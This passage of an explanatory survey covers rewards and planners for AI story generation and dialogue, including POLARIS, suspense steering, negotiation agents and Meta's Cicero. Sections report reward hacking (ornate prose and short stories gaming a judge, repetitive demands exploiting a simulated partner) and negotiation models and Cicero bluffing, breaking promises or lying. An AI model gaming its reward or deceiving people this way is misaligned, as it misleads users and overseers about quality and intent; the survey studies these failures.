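The reward also depended only on the verb. In one plot, Alexander meets a woman, a couple hug, some people commit a robbery, and the last line is "They adored the party." This counts as reaching the goal "admire", although nobody falls in love. The model had learned which verbs tend to come before the goal, which is weaker than learning to write events that lead to it.

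### Rewarding a plan for the real next chapter

In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) trained a model to plan the next chapter of a published novel without seeing it. They treated the author's chapter as a good continuation and rewarded plans that made it easier to predict. Pageshift's model, by contrast, learned by imitating plans that other models had extracted from finished books.

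Gurung and Lapata used 30 books published in 2024 or later, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. Twenty-two of the books supplied 1,004 chapters for training. For each chapter, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model received a sketch of the whole book, a summary of the story so far, notes on three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the chapter itself. It reasoned about this material and then wrote a detailed plan for the chapter. Gurung and Lapata measured how much the plan helped a frozen copy of the same model predict the real chapter. After training, the frozen copy also wrote new chapters from the plans.

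Let x be the information about the story, a the plan and y the real chapter, which has T tokens. The frozen model's perplexity is

PPL(y | x) = p(y | x)^(−1/T)

and the percentage improvement due to the plan is

I = 100 × [1 − PPL(y | x, a) / PPL(y | x)]

Suppose the whole chapter is "Her coat was dry". Without a plan, the frozen model gives the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is 3.16. A plan that mentions the dry coat raises the last probability to 0.3. The product is then 0.03 and the perplexity falls to 2.40, an improvement of 24%.

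In a chapter of 2,000 tokens, tripling the probability of one token improves perplexity by only about 0.055%. Gurung and Lapata therefore set low thresholds for the reward. The last column shows how many tokens would have to triple in probability to reach each threshold in such a chapter, if all other probabilities stayed the same.

| Improvement | Reward | Tokens that must triple |
|---|---|---|
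| Below 0.05% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05% to 1% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1% to 2% | 0.9 | 19 |
| 2% or more | 1 | 37 |

The measure treats all tokens alike, so predicting a minor character's name can raise the reward as much as predicting a crucial clue. A plan that would lead to a better chapter than the author's could receive no reward. But the reward is hard to exploit with fine phrases, because they raise it only if they make the author's own words more likely.

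People who worked in creative writing compared chapters by the trained system with chapters by three other systems. One wrote without a plan, one used plans from the untrained model, and one had learned from the real chapters by ordinary next-token training. The table shows how often the readers preferred the trained system, as estimated by a statistical model of their choices.

| Compared with | Overall | Plot | Creativity |
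|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 76.5% | 52.9% | 81.2% |
| Plans from the untrained model | 64.7% | 62.5% | 70.6% |
| Next-token training on the chapters | 90.0% | 89.5% | 84.2% |

Each comparison used only 20 pairs of chapters, with one judgement per pair. The 64.7% figure is consistent with 11 wins, 6 losses and 3 ties, and chance alone would produce at least 11 wins in 17 about one time in six. It is therefore unclear how much the training improved on simply asking for a plan. The 90% figure is less impressive than it looks because the competing model's chapters were very repetitive.

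Surprisingly, planning hardly improved plot compared with using no plan. Perhaps the synopsis had already settled what would happen, so the plan only added details that readers saw as creative.

The reward's correlation with readers' preferences was only 0.33, and in early trials readers almost always preferred the real chapter to a generated one. Gurung and Lapata never scored a generated chapter during training, so the planner learned to help predict an author's prose, and any benefit to the model's own prose was a side effect.

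### Rewards from a judge

A judge can score a story that has no chosen final event and no published original. Conventional reward models give each story a single score, and developers fit these scores to people's choices between pairs of stories. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) instead trained a generative reward model that writes a comparison of two story continuations before choosing one.

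The researchers started with more than 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had judged. The screenwriters had given no reasons for their choices, so the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate some. They kept about 1,400 examples in which Gemini chose the same story as the screenwriter regardless of which story came first. They trained the judge on these examples, then used reinforcement learning to train it on the remaining pairs and on others where several language models agreed. The reward was +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one.

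The finished judge agreed with screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 new pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 60.0%, and a conventional reward model the same size as the judge agreed on 54.1%, barely better than guessing.

To train a 72-billion-parameter story model, the program picks one draft from each group at random. Every other draft gets +1 if the judge prefers it to that one, and −1 if not. Human evaluators preferred the trained model's stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1% of comparisons and preferred Gemini's in 25.4%; the rest were ties. They also preferred the model's stories to those from a version trained with the conventional reward model 62.7% of the time, so the better judge helped. But the training texts were excerpts of at most 2,000 characters, and each came with an outline. A reward on such a short passage can improve how a scene reads without affecting how a story prepares for a distant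 ending. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their judge reflects the tastes of its annotators.

In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) rewarded whole stories, using Gemini 3 Flash with a detailed rubric as the judge instead of training their own. The rubric awarded up to 100 points for six kinds of merit and deducted up to 151 for ten kinds of fault, with small bonuses and penalties for anything else. Up to 20 points depended on the shape of the plot, and the highest marks required an ending that the earlier events had earned, so a judge that recognised the purpose of Mrs Vane's dry coat could reward it.

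The training data were 1,388 human stories from 100 anthologies, none longer than 4,000 words, with prompts that a language model had worked out from the stories. Each GRPO group contained five drafts by a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and one human story. The human story gives the model something to learn from even when its own drafts all score about the same. Its advantage is

A* = 0.4 × (r* − average reward of the drafts) / standard deviation of the drafts

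after a gradual start. If the drafts average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the human story scores 0.65, then A* is 2, a strong push towards the human author's words.

GPT-5.4, which had played no part in the training, scored the results with the same rubric:

| Writer | All lengths | 8,000 to 12,000 words requested |
|---|---|---|
| Original 9B model | 18.5 | −11.8 |
| Trained with the judge's reward alone | 49.7 | 37.7 |
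| POLARIS, with human stories added | 52.1 | 44.1 |
| Human authors | 68.7 | 71.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the judge's reward. The human stories added little except at the longest lengths, and even that difference could be due to chance, because there was only one training run of each kind.

Two experienced editors or writers, who did not know which model had written which text, preferred POLARIS to the original model in 67.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Against a Qwen model three times its size, POLARIS won 51.2%, effectively a draw. The study covered only 20 prompts, and some were not for stories, including one for the background to a research project on a supermarket's computer system.

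### Scores that rise without better stories

Judges also have biases that training can exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward exploitation, or reward hacking, occurs when training increases the bias term. A model might discover, for example, that the judge likes ornate prose.

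Rajendhran and colleagues encountered this problem while developing their reward. Models trained on the rubric's merits began to write purple prose, so the researchers added a fault category for overwrought language. Very short stories also scored too well, because they gave the judge fewer sentences to criticise, so the researchers multiplied the reward by the square root of the ratio of the story's length to a target length. A story a quarter as long as the target therefore keeps half its reward.

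The prose remained ornate even with the new fault category. On a separate 20-point scale for purple prose, where higher is worse, POLARIS scored 14.5, the original model 15.5 and GPT-5.4 6.8. The human evaluators still complained of heavy language, jargon and contradictory details. An automatic judge gave one POLARIS ghost story 83 out of 100, with full marks for coherence. One evaluator called the same story "Just bizarre. Not scary. Not a ghost story." and gave it 1 out of 5, but the other gave it 4.

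Repairing a reward can also create new weaknesses, because every extra term gives the model something else to exploit (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). LongWriter-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues trained to write very long texts, may be an example. Its reward averaged scores for length, writing quality and format. The researchers foresaw that a model could reach the required length by repeating nearly identical paragraphs, so they included a repetition penalty in the format score.

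When Rajendhran and colleagues tested LongWriter-Zero on short-story prompts, it wrote about 10,000 words whether the prompt asked for 2,000 or 12,000. In a typical output, 58% of the lines were exact copies of earlier ones. These results are a good reason to doubt that LongWriter-Zero's high scores elsewhere apply to fiction, but they do not prove that the model had learned to exploit its reward. The prompts differed from those in its training, it repeated itself much less on two other benchmarks, and the testers had a competing model.

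The evidence for planning from Wu and colleagues is also mixed. They trained one version of their model to plan before writing and another to write immediately. On their own benchmark, the difference in ratings implies that the planning version would win about 96% of direct comparisons. On an outside benchmark, the planning version scored 8.12 out of 10 and the other scored 8.04. In literature and art, the scores were 7.8 and 7.6.

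### The same story again

Even an unbiased judge could lead a model to write the same story repeatedly. Many systems limit how far training can move a model from its original probabilities p, with a penalty of strength β. The best possible policy under this penalty is

π(story) ∝ p(story) × exp(reward / β)

This resembles the steering formula in section five, with the reward replacing the chance of reaching a goal. Suppose two stories are equally likely before training and earn rewards of 0.80 and 0.79. The trained model should write the first about 52% of the time if β is 0.1, but almost every time if β is 0.001, even though the second earns nearly the same reward. Gurung and Lapata kept such a penalty, but LongWriter-Zero and POLARIS trained without one.

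Studies of language models generally find a loss of variety. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) cites a test of storytelling and idea generation in which preference training made the word choice of Llama 2 models three to six times less random. It also argues that GRPO and similar methods inherently reduce diversity. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites work that traces the recurring names, settings and professions in models' stories to the preference data rather than the original training texts. Part of the cause may be that people prefer familiar writing. If so, a judge that matched their preferences perfectly would still encourage models to write similar stories.

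*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) adds a reward for differences between stories in genre, style, tone and named characters or places. A language model identifies these features, because simpler measures of difference in wording or meaning would be easy to exploit. The reward does not cover plot structure, so a group of stories could differ in all these respects and still end with the same confession that nothing earlier in the story sets up.

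Wan and Chen come closer to rewarding a prepared ending. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using their system NSTAgent, which records a story's "promises", or what it has led readers to expect. Part of the reward depends on whether each new promise is specific and still open, and whether the story supports each payoff that the model marks as complete. For Mrs Vane, the model would earn credit for recording that her coat needs an explanation, and again for an accusation that provides one. The training chapters continue stories that the original model began, so the model also has to deal with unresolved plot points like those it leaves in its own stories.

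## Aiming at a reader's response

A program can check whether Mrs Vane is convicted in a story, but suspense and laughter are readers' responses. If the detective announced her guilt in the first paragraph, readers would no longer wonder who did it, even if every event stayed the same. A writer who aims at suspense therefore needs to estimate what readers expect at each point.

Wagner and colleagues describe formal definitions of suspense and surprise that Ely, Frankel and Kamenica published in 2015. Suspense is the variance of the outcomes that a reader thinks possible, and surprise is the distance between what the reader believed and what happens. If a reader gives Mrs Vane's guilt a probability of p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9. If she turns out to be guilty, the surprise is 0.5 for a reader who gave her guilt a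 probability of 0.5, and 0.1 for a reader who gave it 0.9.

This framework assumes that readers' beliefs are right on average, so suspects they consider 70% likely to be guilty turn out guilty 70% of the time. Wagner and colleagues object that a well-made mystery could not mislead such readers, even though misleading readers fairly is much of the genre's point.

### Model stories and human stories

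In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 819 Wikipedia plot summaries of recent films. For each film, GPT-4 wrote a new summary from the genre, a reworded title and the opening situation. Annotators then marked five turning points in 440 of the summaries. The first three, in which the story gets going and the characters commit themselves, came at about the same place in the human-written and GPT-4 plots. The major setback and the climax came earlier in GPT-4's plots, which often introduced them briefly and resolved them quickly.

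GPT-4 also wrote fewer unhappy endings than people did. The hero's fortunes fell steadily in 14.6% of the human plots and fell, rose and fell again in 9.3%, compared with 1.3% and 1.7% of GPT-4's plots. More than half of GPT-4's plots followed the same pattern, in which the hero gets into trouble and out again.

Tian and colleagues traced emotional intensity by having GPT-4 pick three adjectives for the main character's feelings in each sentence, then looking up the strength of those adjectives in a word list. The human plots scored higher throughout, and the gap widened in the second half. But a character's feelings don't reliably predict a reader's. A spy who walks cheerfully into a trap would score low, while readers who know about the trap may be tense.

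Other researchers measure what a reader could expect. Wilmot and Keller (2020), in *Modelling Suspense in Short Stories as Uncertainty Reduction over Neural Representation*, came close to human accuracy in predicting people's sentence-by-sentence suspense ratings. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, applied a related idea to newer models. After each sentence i of a story, one model writes 100 possible endings and another compares them with what really follows:

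u(i) = (number of endings that do not match) / 100

| Stories | Average u | Average u in the last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 0.765 | 0.607 |
| Amateur writers in workshops | 0.693 | 0.311 |
| Amateur writers on a public website | 0.656 | 0.375 |
| Ten leading language models | 0.630 | 0.215 |

Guesses about the ending made in the last fifth of a story were right nearly four times in five for stories written by models, compared with two in five for stories from *The New Yorker*. A popular benchmark that uses a model as judge ranked the two groups in the opposite order.

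Sui and colleagues acknowledge that unpredictability is only part of suspense, since an incoherent story is also hard to predict. In a small check with human readers, five annotators rated the tension of six model-written stories, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.66 with the measure's. A random ranking of six stories would correlate at least that well about one time in eleven.

A detailed plan narrowed the gap. Sui and colleagues had a model list seven scenes from a published story, adapt them to a new idea, and specify what each scene should reveal or withhold. With this plan, u in the last fifth of the story rose from 0.137 to 0.340 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.329 to 0.443 for GPT-5.2.

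Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, found related differences on a much larger scale. They compared about 10,000 human short stories with stories that five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote from the same premises. Of the models' stories, 79% had no subplots, compared with 57% of the human ones. Human authors jumped around in time more, which can delay a revelation. The models' narrators were more likely to explain the theme (77% compared with 52%). Events escalated least in Claude's stories.

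*CASPER in the Machine* (2026) found that characters in model-written stories change more often than those in human ones, and more often reach a definite conclusion, so "flat" is not quite the right word for these stories. The problem may be that readers can predict the change. *Echoes in AI* (2025) had models generate alternative versions of stories and checked which parts of the plot recurred. Parts of the models' own stories recurred more than parts of human ones. In one human example, the model rarely came up with the turning points or the twist ending.

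### Does preference training flatten drama?

Tian and colleagues suggested that training on human preferences might make models' stories more cheerful, but did not test this. *Narrative Flattening* compares four versions of the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo, taken after next-token training alone, instruction tuning, preference training, and final reinforcement learning. Each version continued the same human-written stories, and a classifier labelled the main emotion in every sentence. For stories from *The New Yorker*, the shares of sentences by emotion were roughly as follows.

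| Emotion | Human authors | Next-token training only | After all stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The first version was more dramatic than the human authors, and the last was much less so.

Preference training seems to be only part of the cause. The study also measured how unevenly a text moves between topics, since human authors tend to dwell on one thing and then shift abruptly. This unevenness was 8% below the human level after next-token training, 15% below after instruction tuning and 22% below after preference training, and the final training stage after that made no difference. Instruction tuning therefore accounts for as much of the decline as preference training does, although a change in the prompt format may explain some of the drop after instruction tuning.

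Results from other models also weaken the claim. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together made up 41% of the sentences by human authors. In OLMo, training cut their share from about 80% to 20%. In the other models, it fell from 68% to 39% (Qwen), 68% to 35% (Llama) and 55% to 33% (Gemma), which brought all three closer to the human level. Every model's stories became calmer, but only OLMo's share ended up far below the human level. The study did not test whether readers found the calmer stories duller.

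### Planning the hero's failures

Xie and Riedl (2024), in *Creating Suspenseful Stories*, based a planner on a psychological theory by Gerrig and Bernardo. On this theory, readers try to solve the protagonist's problem, and feel suspense as the ways out become fewer or less likely to work. They can feel it even for James Bond, whose survival they do not doubt. The planner prompts a language model in five steps:

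1. Invent a protagonist, a goal and a disaster that will follow if the protagonist fails.
2. Choose the action the protagonist is most likely to take.
3. Find a reason why that action fails.
4. Choose a new action, given that all the earlier ones failed, and repeat. The last action succeeds.
5. Expand each action and its failure into a chapter, in which the protagonist does not know that the plan will fail.

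In one example, the spy Max Sterling must stop a terrorist group from attacking a summit. He bugs a meeting, but a double agent warns the group. Sterling then approaches a defector, who is too frightened to help, and finally breaks into the group's encrypted messages. IPOCL could not have produced a story in which the terrorists fail, because its characters always achieve their goals.

Ninety people compared stories by the planner with stories that ChatGPT wrote directly from the same background. They found the planner's story more suspenseful 84.9% of the time and ChatGPT's 11.8% of the time, and they enjoyed the planner's more by 67.9% to 19.4%. The planner's stories may have benefited from being long, but they also beat stories by Re3, another system for long stories, on suspense by 81.1% to 6.8%.

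A much simpler plan achieved much of this. When the prompt specified only that the protagonist fails twice, for unspecified reasons, and then succeeds, readers found the result more suspenseful than ChatGPT's ordinary stories by 72.3% to 12.7%. The full planner still beat this version by 80.4% to 9.9%. It is less clear that the planner works for the reason given in the theory, since only 55.1% of readers thought the protagonist's successive actions became less likely to succeed.

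Xie and Riedl also tested preparation directly by adding small clues to a coming failure. The clues made stories more suspenseful for 57.9% of readers and less suspenseful for 10.9%. Explaining the failure in advance rather than afterwards made no significant difference.

### Following a predicted curve

Raising suspense as high as possible is not always the right goal. Readers need some relief, and a comedian needs setups between the jokes. Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, instead try to reproduce the way responses rise and fall in human work. They divide a text into segments and represent the reader's response after each one as a number from 0 to 100. Three models work together on the next segment:

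1. A steering model reads the text and the reader's current score or earlier scores, and predicts the next response, h. It is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that the researchers trained on human texts.
2. A writer model, either GPT-5.5 or an unmodified Qwen3.5, receives h and writes six candidate segments.
3. A measuring model, GPT-5.4-mini, estimates the reader's response rₙ to each candidate n.

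The program keeps the candidate whose score is closest to the prediction:

n* = argminₙ |rₙ − h|

Suppose that Mrs Vane has just hung up her coat, the suspense score is 35, and the steering model predicts a score of 60. The scores below are invented.

| Candidate | Score | Distance from 60 |
|---|---|---|
| She asks for a drink | 42 | 18 |
| The telephone rings, but nobody speaks | 71 | 11 |
| She won't say who else is in the building | 55 | 5 |
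| Something heavy falls upstairs | 63 | 3 |
| She takes a gun from her bag | 78 | 18 |
| She asks when the last ferry leaves | 48 | 12 |

The program keeps the noise upstairs and rejects the gun, although the gun is the most suspenseful option. The next prediction starts from the measured 63 rather than the steering model's target of 60.

Li and colleagues used about 4,000 clips of stand-up comedy for humour and 1,733 short stories, mostly fables, for suspense. GPT-5.4-mini scored these too, so the steering model learned from simulated responses to human work.

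They tested the system on 514 of the clips and 220 of the stories. Each method continued a text ten times from the same opening, and only the continuation closest to the original's curve r* counted:

error = minₖ average over t of |rₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ − rₜ*|

A separate model rated coherence from 1 to 5.

| Writer and method | Humour: error | Humour: coherence | Suspense: error | Suspense: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
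| Qwen, ordinary prompt | 8.97 | 3.68 | 8.30 | 3.90 |
| Qwen, with a human example in the prompt | 9.67 | 3.62 | 8.69 | 3.87 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on human texts | 7.94 | 2.59 | 5.50 | 3.34 |
| Qwen, steered | 6.98 | 3.59 | 7.32 | 3.75 |
| GPT-5.5, ordinary prompt | 14.94 | 4.53 | 7.34 | 4.56 |
| GPT-5.5, with a human example in the prompt | 15.08 | 4.53 | 7.26 | 4.56 |
| GPT-5.5, steered | 9.73 | 4.55 | 6.31 | 4.53 |

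Steering reduced the error by 12% (Qwen on suspense) to 35% (GPT-5.5 on humour) and lowered coherence by at most 0.15 points. Showing the writer an example barely helped. Fine-tuning matched the suspense curves better than steering did, but lowered coherence by 14% for suspense and 30% for humour.

Steering improves comedy because an unsteered model tends to put a joke in nearly every segment. In a routine about a new way of teaching arithmetic, the human comedian uses one segment for setup, while unsteered Qwen uses the same segment to joke that the pupil may have drawn a map to Mars. The steered version delivers its punchline one segment later.

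Most of the improvement came from choosing among candidates. Keeping the closest of six segments achieved about two-thirds to nine-tenths of the full reduction, even when the writer never saw h.

The steering model's predictions also depend less on the story than one might expect. Its average error in predicting the next suspense score was 2.49, compared with 3.01 for a tiny network that was given only the earlier scores and the story's length. GPT-5.5, without special training, had an average error of 7.06, worse than the 4.76 from adding a randomly chosen change to the current score. Much of what the steering model learned may therefore be how suspense usually rises and falls in a fable.

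The system can change a story when given a different goal. It wrote three versions of a fable about a worm who fails to wave to his friends, all with the same opening and happy ending. In one, suspense jumps to 86 just before the end, while in another it peaks early and fades. But the steering model sets a target only one segment ahead, so the method doesn't direct the writer to plant a clue for a shock five segments later, as Xie and Riedl's outline could.

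### Simulated readers and real ones

GPT-5.4-mini helped choose the segments and also graded the finished texts. If it overestimated how much suspense storms create, the program would choose storms more often and the grades would improve, regardless of how readers responded.

Li and colleagues checked this model against ten native English speakers, who rated texts segment by segment. The model's scores broadly followed their ratings, but when two scores differed by less than 10 points, they didn't reliably show which segment people had found more suspenseful or funny. Steering reduced the average error by only 1 to 5 points. An average over hundreds of texts can reveal a difference that small, but a reader might not notice it in any one story.

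In a second study, five people judged each pair of continuations, choosing the one that better matched the response to the human original. The majority agreed with GPT-5.4-mini on 82% of the suspense pairs and 72% of the humour pairs. Li and colleagues had selected only pairs in which the model's scores for the two continuations differed by more than 20 points, so these were the easy cases.

They also used human ratings to test the system on eight openings of each kind. With steering, the error on a nine-point scale fell from 1.44 to 0.95 for humour but rose from 0.92 to 1.10 for suspense. Neither change was statistically significant. The suspense texts were also bullet-point summaries of about 250 words in total, so the test provides little evidence about suspense that depends on wording.

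Matching a human curve is also a different goal from engaging a reader. A model judge rated how engaging GPT-5.5's texts were, and steering changed the average rating from 3.66 to 3.59 out of 5 for comedy and from 3.09 to 3.11 for suspense. Xie and Riedl asked people which story made them feel more suspense. Li and colleagues did not ask readers to compare the methods this way, because people's responses varied so widely that a reliable answer would have been too expensive.

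## Dialogue systems with a separate planner

Unlike the reader of a printed story, a listener in a dialogue can reply with doubts that the program then has to answer. To handle this, many dialogue systems use a planner to choose a conversational move, such as making an offer or answering a doubt, and a language generator to put the move into words.

### Conversation as a series of choices

Suppose a program is asking a man to give to a charity. Researchers describe the task in five terms:

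- The state is the situation at a given turn, including the man's beliefs and mood. The program can't observe these, so it relies on the history h, which is the conversation so far.
- A move a is what the program does next, such as asking for a donation.
- The reply is what the man then says.
- The reward r might be 1 if he agrees to give and 0 otherwise.
- The dialogue policy π chooses a move from the history.

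Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *DiPS*, write the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected return over T turns:

max over π of E[ Σₜ₌₁ᵀ γᵗ⁻¹ rₜ ]

E is the average over all the ways the conversation might go, and the discount γ, usually a little below 1, makes early success worth more than late success. Suppose the man would agree to an immediate request 30% of the time and would otherwise leave. If the program first explained how the charity spends its money, he would agree on the next turn 50% of the time. With γ = 0.9, the immediate request is worth 0.30 and the explanation is worth 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45. The explanation is the better first move, although it brings no reward by itself. Here a speech act only makes some replies more likely, whereas in Cohen and Perrault's planner it had a fixed effect on the hearer.

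In a conversation, somebody else writes half the text. That person has other aims, may hide them, and can walk away, whereas a storyteller can make a character agree whenever the plot needs it. The program also can't take back a remark and try a different one. Records of past conversations don't remove this limitation, because they show how people replied to the offers they received but not how they would have replied to other offers. Most planners are therefore trained with a simulated partner.

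### Simulating the rest of a negotiation

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained a small neural network to negotiate with a partner over how to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each side had private values for the items, which added up to 10 points, and neither side scored anything without a deal. The network learned from 5,808 dialogues between people by predicting the words of both speakers. It wrote fluent messages but gave in too easily.

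One remedy was reinforcement learning, in which the network negotiated with a fixed copy of itself and training increased its score. The other, which needs no further training, was to use rollouts. Before each message, the program does the following:

1. It samples ten candidate messages.
2. For each candidate, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, writing both sides.
3. It sends the candidate with the highest average value.

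The value of a candidate u is

R(u) = E[ r(o) × p(o | x) ]

Here x is a simulated conversation, o is the division of items the network infers from it, and r(o) is the score for that division. The factor p(o | x) lowers the value of unclear deals, because both sides get zero if they record different divisions.

Reinforcement learning can also make a system's messages less like human language. This happened when Lewis and colleagues let both networks learn from their negotiations, because the score did not reward normal English. They therefore kept one network fixed and gave the other a round of training on human dialogues after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. The trained network still predicted human messages slightly less well than before, although this may partly reflect a change in strategy.

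The systems then negotiated with people, who believed that their partners were human. Failed negotiations count as zero in these averages.

| System | Its score | Human partner's score | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The system that used both methods outscored its human partners, but it earned slightly less than the network that only imitated people. It got better terms when it made a deal, but it lost many more deals. Against the imitation network, it scored 8.3 and reached a deal 94.4% of the time. It had learned to keep rephrasing the same demand, which worked on the simulated partner but annoyed people so much that they preferred to leave with nothing. It also began messages with "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. In the human dialogues,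 messages that began this way usually came at the end of the conversation, so the simulated partner probably tended to accept whatever followed.

Lewis and colleagues also report that their models learned to deceive. In one negotiation, only the hats were worth points to the model. It first asked for everything except the ball, then offered to give up the rest in return for the hats, and got all 10 points. This resembles a bluff, but a program can do it without representing what its partner believes, as long as it has learned that conversations with a large opening demand tend to end well.

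### Choosing a move before wording it

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, separated strategy from language to prevent this kind of drift. They collected 6,682 dialogues in which people haggled over items from the website Craigslist. In one, the seller of a ten-year-old television wants $275, and the buyer offers $150. The system handles such an offer in three stages:

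1. A parser uses simple rules to reduce the message to a coarse dialogue act, propose(150).
2. A manager looks at the sequence of acts so far and chooses the next one, such as counter(245).
3. A generator finds a sentence that a person used for a similar act in a similar context, and inserts the new price.

The manager chooses among fewer than ten types of act. Reinforcement learning adjusts only this choice, so it can't corrupt the sentences. When He and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a system that chose individual words, its three most common sentences made up between 82% and 100% of everything it wrote, depending on the reward. When the reward was the system's own profit, people rated the word-based system 1.7 out of 5 for human-like behaviour and the act-based system 2.8.

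But choosing better words didn't fix the strategy. The profit score was 1 if the agent got its target price, 0 at the midpoint between the two sides' targets, and −1 if there was no deal. The act-based system got its full target price whenever it closed a deal, but it did so in only 22% of negotiations, so its average score was about −0.56. A version that learned which type of act to choose but set prices with a hand-written split-the-difference rule averaged about −0.08 and was rated more human, at 3.6. He and colleagues blame the act-based system's failures on the simulated partner, which often agreed after a few turns of insistence.

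### How Cicero plans and talks

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. They negotiate privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders at once. Promises are not binding, but a player can rarely advance without help from others. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a Meta program that combines a planner with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on messages from about 40,000 games.

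Cicero begins by predicting what each player will do. A network trained on human games estimates the probability τ(a) of every plausible set of orders a, given the board and the player's conversation with Cicero. Imitation alone is unreliable because the network may learn accidental links between what players say and what they do. Cicero therefore assumes that each player i wants to do well but also tends to act as people usually do in that position:

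Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ × D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

The first term is the value of player i's policy π, given the policies of the other players. D measures how far this policy departs from the human prediction τ, and λ sets the penalty for departing from it. If the others' policies are fixed, the best choice is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(u(a) / λ)

This has the same form as the formula for a story model trained with a penalty. In an invented example, England has promised to withdraw a fleet, and the imitation network gives withdrawal a probability of 90% and attack 10%. If attacking is worth 0.1 more to England than withdrawing, the predicted chance of withdrawal is 77% when λ is 0.1, but 24% when λ is 0.03. The planner repeats the calculation for each player, adjusting each prediction to the others. It estimates the value of actions with a network that learned by playing against itself, under a similar penalty for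 departing from human play. Without that penalty, self-play had produced strategies that human allies could not work with.

Cicero then chooses its own orders as the best response to these predictions, with a much smaller penalty for departing from human habits. For each message, it also picks the orders for the recipient that are best for Cicero, from among those the recipient is likely to accept or would benefit from. These two sets of orders form the intent of the message.

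The language model writes a message to fit the intent. Human messages aren't labeled with intents, so Bakhtin and colleagues trained another model to infer them, using games in which the players seemed to be telling the truth. When only the intent changes, the message changes with it. Playing England, Cicero asks France for support if it plans to take Belgium, and offers support if it plans to help France take Belgium. Experts judged 93% of messages written with an intent to be consistent with the plan, compared with 83% of those written without one.

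Finally, several filters check the message. Some detect nonsense, one detects contradictions with the intent, and another removes messages that would weaken Cicero's position, such as those that reveal an attack to its victim. Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, so it can work around obstacles, which most story systems cannot do. In one test position, it proposed a truce to England, and its moves depended on the reply. When England agreed, Cicero withdrew its fleet and began to move its armies off the coast. When England refused, it attacked. When England also asked it to vacate two territories, it withdrew only the fleet.

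In 2022 Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 opponents who did not know it was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

### Winning without persuading

League scores don't show whether Cicero won through its messages or its moves. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) first had copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games. Three of the seven copies in each game could send messages. They sent normal messages in 60 games, only messages about moves in 60, and random messages from old games in 60. The better of the first two conditions gained 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that count towards victory) than random messages did, with a 95% interval of −0.5 to 0.9, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 more.

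They then ran 24 games that included people, and a copy of Cicero won 20 of them. Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. Cicero was clearly strong, but the 20 wins exaggerate its advantage. A better sign of its strength is that, for each of the seven powers, it finished with more supply centres on average than people playing that power.

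To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's intended orders before the negotiation. An attempt succeeded if the recipient's final orders included a suggested move that was not in the intended ones. The researchers also counted broken commitments, in which a player agreed to a move and then did not make it.

| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
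|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

Cicero was about half as successful as people at changing a human player's plans. This may be partly due to its design. It tends to suggest moves it already expects the recipient to make, and those don't count as persuasion if the recipient had already planned them. The players also knew that some of their opponents were programs and became good at identifying them, so they may have ignored good suggestions because they came from a machine. The study therefore shows that Cicero can win without much persuasion, but not how persuasive its messages would be if people thought a human had sent them.

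### Did Cicero deceive?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. *AI Deception* (2023) disputes this, citing messages from its games. It accuses Cicero of making a commitment it never intended to keep, breaking deals, and telling plain lies, including one about having a girlfriend.

Cicero's design explains how it could send false messages without planning to deceive. It writes each message to fit the orders it intends at that moment. If a later message changes its plan, Cicero can break a promise that matched its intentions at the time. The filter for contradictions also missed about a third of them in a test. The remark about a girlfriend is a separate case, because an intent contains only military orders and does nothing to keep the rest of a message truthful.

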